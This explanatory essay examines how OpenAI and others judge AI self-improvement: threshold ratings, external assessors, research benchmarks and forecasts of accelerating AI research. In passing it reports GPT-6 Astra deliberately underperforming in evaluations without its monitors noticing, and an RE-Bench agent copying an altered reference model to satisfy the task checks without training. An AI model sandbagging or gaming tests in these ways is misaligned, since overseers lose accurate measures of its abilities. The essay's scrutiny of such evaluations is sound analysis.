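GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is the first externally deployed model that OpenAI has rated High for self-improvement. The company's announcement, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), does not rule out that a model used only inside OpenAI reached High earlier.

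OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that the company used to assess whether the model reached High from "additional informational assessments". The GPT-6 Astra card had listed all five self-improvement tests together. The new arrangement at least makes it clearer which tests affect the rating.

OpenAI also had internal evidence. It estimated that AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* on 8 September 2026, five days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. If one assistant adds one day's work per researcher per day, the agents had already passed the High threshold in quantity of work, although OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below High.

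The two assessments may still be compatible. Three days of routine work could help a researcher less than one day of a strong engineer's work, and OpenAI's staff may have been using more capable models than the public had. But the definition of High is based on the effect on researchers, which the estimate addresses and none of the five tests measures directly.

A rating based on tests also depends on the model doing its best. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. The company had designed the situation to push Astra to evade the monitors, so the finding is not evidence that it held back on the self-improvement tests, but it does make a low score less reassuring. Under the framework, OpenAI should find a way of testing that overcomes such underperformance, or else assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

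Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, credited OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. OpenAI had increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but he did not expect these steps to be enough when it mattered most.

### Does the Critical threshold come too late?

The May 2026 critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold for Critical would take effect far too late. It sets aside the leading indicator because there is little time left to act once a model is better at research than the best humans.

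For the lagging indicator, the critic takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress jumps straight from its normal pace to five times that pace. Six months at that speed would produce 30 months of normal progress, which the critic rounds up to about three years. Assuming a sudden jump is generous to OpenAI, because a gradual acceleration would add further progress before the six months began. The critic also expects the pace to keep rising to ten or twenty times normal. According to the critic, Anthropic used a twofold acceleration as its threshold.

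The calculation leaves out the framework's requirement for extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. Under this requirement, OpenAI could act before the several months were over. But the framework doesn't specify how confident the forecast has to be, and OpenAI makes the forecast itself.

The critic's objection about measurement is harder to answer, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or explained how to tell whether two are equivalent. The critic points to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly the algorithms for a model's initial training improve, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that this kind of uncertainty might make a fivefold acceleration undetectable.

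That interval spans a factor of only about three, so a lasting fivefold acceleration would probably show up in this trend. But many recent gains have come from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely, and a few months is a short time to detect a change. This difficulty matters more because, under OpenAI's own rules, a Tracked Category should be measurable.

The critic proposed a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would have to stop when a model's time horizon reached two months. The time horizon, a measure from METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. The critic took two months to be roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would measure the time horizon. In May 2026 it was doubling about every three and a half months,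 and the critic thought this rate left around two years to prepare.

The critic admits that two months is an arbitrary figure, but it would commit OpenAI to a number before the decision became urgent. The test would be expensive, though, because somebody has to establish how long the tasks take people, and a collection of two-month tasks could take years of skilled work. A model could also do very well on METR's tasks without speeding up OpenAI's research to the same degree.

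The critic also objects that the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than its competitor, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These are real conditions, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the last one.

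Cybersecurity provides a precedent for how OpenAI acts at the Critical level. In 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards until it did, and released the model in September with a Critical rating. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to a pause while OpenAI put safeguards in place, rather than the long halt the critic seems to want.

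### Who checks the rating

OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses and runs the tests, and interprets the results, although it has a commercial interest in releasing its models. The critic found that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only Tracked Category without an outside evaluator. For cybersecurity, the card listed the security company Irregular and government institutes in the United States and Britain as outside evaluators.

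OpenAI says in an account of its external testing that independent teams have evaluated early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that METR measured GPT-5's time horizon. That measurement is relevant to AI research because the research involves many long tasks. But OpenAI describes outside testing as a supplement to the evaluations under its framework, so it doesn't give outsiders a say over the rating.

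In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects the promise to public alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Later that month, Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI had published principles for such assessments, including time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

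The first assessors followed in November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work concerns alignment and safeguards:

- According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors.
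- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans another assessment of its monitoring.
- In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

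This scrutiny is useful, and Apollo's question will matter more as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. But none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI gave a model the right self-improvement rating, so the critic's complaint about self-certification still holds.

The assessors also have less freedom than employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

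Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought these conversations were important because outside researchers learn from them what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. METR has already used internal data at Anthropic to assess how much AI is speeding up research, so an outside check on self-improvement is possible if a company allows it.

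## What the scores can say about the speed of AI progress

Getting from a higher score on MLE-bench or PaperBench to faster AI progress takes four steps, and each one assumes something that neither test measures:

1. Agents that score higher can do more of the engineering work at an AI company. This assumes that the test tasks resemble the real work, and that people don't lose the time they save by having to check the results.
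2. Research goes faster when agents do more of the engineering. This assumes that engineering was holding the research back.
3. Faster research produces better models sooner. This assumes that the company has enough computing power to test the extra ideas, and that good ideas don't become too hard to find.
4. Better models speed up the research again. This assumes that they can take on work that still needs people, and that this gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

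### How close the tests are to research

MLE-bench uses Kaggle problems, which are tidier than real research, and PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate existing papers. An agent could therefore do well on both benchmarks without coming up with anything new.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, tested invention more directly. They took seven competitions from machine-learning conferences on open problems, such as making a trained model forget particular data or merging several language models into one. They left out problems that an agent could solve by applying a standard method or trying endless settings. Each agent started from simple working code and had five hours for most tasks. Its score was the share of the gap it closed between that code and the best human entry:

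$$\frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{top human}} - s_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100\%$$

The best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model, averaged 9.3%, even though the researchers counted only the best of its eight attempts at each task. Most of that average came from the rainfall prediction task, where it scored 43.1%. Its average on the other six tasks was below 4%.

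These results are weak evidence about today's agents. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they all ran in MLAB, the scaffold in which GPT-4o did worst on MLE-bench.

In a more informative side experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o good ideas from leading papers and top competitors' reports, and its average score fell from 5.4% to 3.5%. Ideas from another AI system raised it to 7.1%. With only seven tasks, differences of this size could be chance. But if a lack of ideas had been the main problem, the human ideas should have helped a lot. GPT-4o apparently also had trouble turning ideas into working code.

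That gives some support to Chan and colleagues' argument that Kaggle competitions still test core research skills. A researcher with a brilliant idea won't get far if they can't get a training run to work. On this view, a low score is good evidence that an agent can't automate research, but an agent with a high score may still be unable to find a problem worth working on.

High scores may also come sooner than the research ability they are supposed to indicate. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Benchmarks mostly test abilities that are easy to measure.

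### How much faster research would go

Even if agents can do the engineering, the effect on research depends on how much of the work is engineering. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that engineering takes up half of research time, and that agents do it ten times faster while everything else takes as long as before. If $p$ is the share of the work that speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster it goes, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

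$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}} = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 1.8$$

This formula is Amdahl's law. Making the agents a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speedup only to 1.98, and it could never exceed 2, because people would still do the other half of the work at their usual speed. If agents did 90% of the work ten times faster, research would go 5.3 times faster. A rising medal rate shows that agents are getting better at engineering, but it doesn't show whether they can take over the other half.

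Real companies may be less rigid than this. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark (2026) reported that engineers at their company, Anthropic, were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers now work, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. According to the discussion of that estimate, code output could at most have doubled if the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck.

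So an eightfold rise suggests that people have changed how they work, perhaps by trying several versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Much of the extra code may also add little. One person in the discussion described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Faster research doesn't speed up the improvement of models by the same factor, either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. (That range fits if algorithms previously supplied between half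 and two-thirds of progress.)

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$, matter equally:

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times the labour. In the illustration, a tenfold speed-up in half of the work makes research labour 1.8 times as productive, which would make algorithmic progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, models would then improve about 17% faster.

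Easy discoveries also tend to come first, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up a faster pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that to double the pace of progress, researchers at Anthropic would now have to work about ten times as fast as they could without AI. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra stresses how uncertain the estimate is.

The feedback accelerates only if research labour grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery. Leaving computing power aside, suppose a new model doubles the effective amount of research labour. If the next improvement of the same size requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it will arrive in 75% of the time the last one took, and progress will speed up. If it requires three times as much work, it will take 50% longer, and progress will slow down.

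A shortage of computing power could also slow the feedback. Pachocki thinks researchers discover new algorithms largely while scaling up, and he observes that algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to computing power. If the discoveries depend on computing power, a company that adds automated researchers without adding chips may make less progress than it expects.

Human judgement could be a limit too, as long as people have to decide which experiments are worth running. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people still supplied the goals. MLE-bench and PaperBench can't show whether agents are close to setting those goals themselves, because both tests give the agent its goal.

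### What forecasters took from the benchmarks

Sherburn says the *Financial Times* and the Lex Fridman podcast have featured his public benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used MLE-bench as evidence for a forecast in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). He put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* that he gave 30% for 2027 and based his case mainly on benchmark trends.

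One of those trends was the rise in MLE-bench scores from 16.9% to 64.4%. Others concerned software repair, reproducing published results and METR's time horizon. Clark concluded that most of the building blocks for AI systems that train their own successors were in place. The MLE-bench figures support the claim that agents had become much better engineers, although better scaffolds account for part of the rise. They don't show when AI systems will be able to train their successors, because nobody knows what medal rate, if any, corresponds to that ability.

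Clark seems to accept something close to this. A month later, he and Favaro wrote that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has relied more on METR's tests, including RE-Bench. In RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues compared agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. PaperBench showed a similar pattern, in which o1 started fast and then stalled. Both comparisons used models that are now old.

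Agents could also score well on RE-Bench without doing the work. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with METR's Neev Parikh, describes an agent that had to train a model quickly. It instead altered the reference model and copied that over, which met all the criteria with no training time.

METR also takes some of the tasks for its time horizon measure from RE-Bench. The time horizon is easier to use in a forecast than a medal rate because it is measured in human working time and has no maximum. The AI Futures Project originally used it to predict when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

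The measure also has problems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by June 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI objects that much human work is less well defined and harder to check than METR's tasks, an objection that also applies to Kaggle's.

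Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted "huge weaknesses" in their use of time horizons. They didn't know what time horizon would be enough to replace human engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, then extrapolate how quickly that gain doubles.

The group's best-known forecast shows how progress on measurable quantities can differ from research speed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The group thought that was the most likely year, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities the scenario predicted had progressed at about 65% of its pace, and they later raised that estimate to about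 75%. By November 2026, however, the group thought that AI was speeding up research about as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

### Direct evidence from inside the companies

That November estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025.

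METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. METR looked at how fast the index rose from one model to the next. This shows directly whether models are improving faster, so there is no need to infer it from how well an agent does research tasks.

The scores don't show why AI progress has sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, because Anthropic removed it from the published report, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

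The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so its realism is open to the same doubt as that of MLE-bench.

The acceleration would have been harder to see from public scores alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the results for released models could fit steady progress with a single jump. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors.) Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that explanation, in his view, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Any benchmark that outsiders can run only on released models, including MLE-bench and PaperBench,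 has the same weakness.

The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

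The report also changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

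They reached their forecast by several methods:

| What the method extrapolates | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| How much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The extra research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
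| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from a score on MLE-bench or PaperBench. They point to similar dates, but several of them depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff reports may be too optimistic, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one row.

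Pachocki also relies on internal evidence. He strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, "based on internal results" that he doesn't describe, and he cites no public benchmark. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he has an interest in people believing that the company's research is going well. But in the same essay he argues for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety standards, which makes it less likely that he is trying to promote the company's products.
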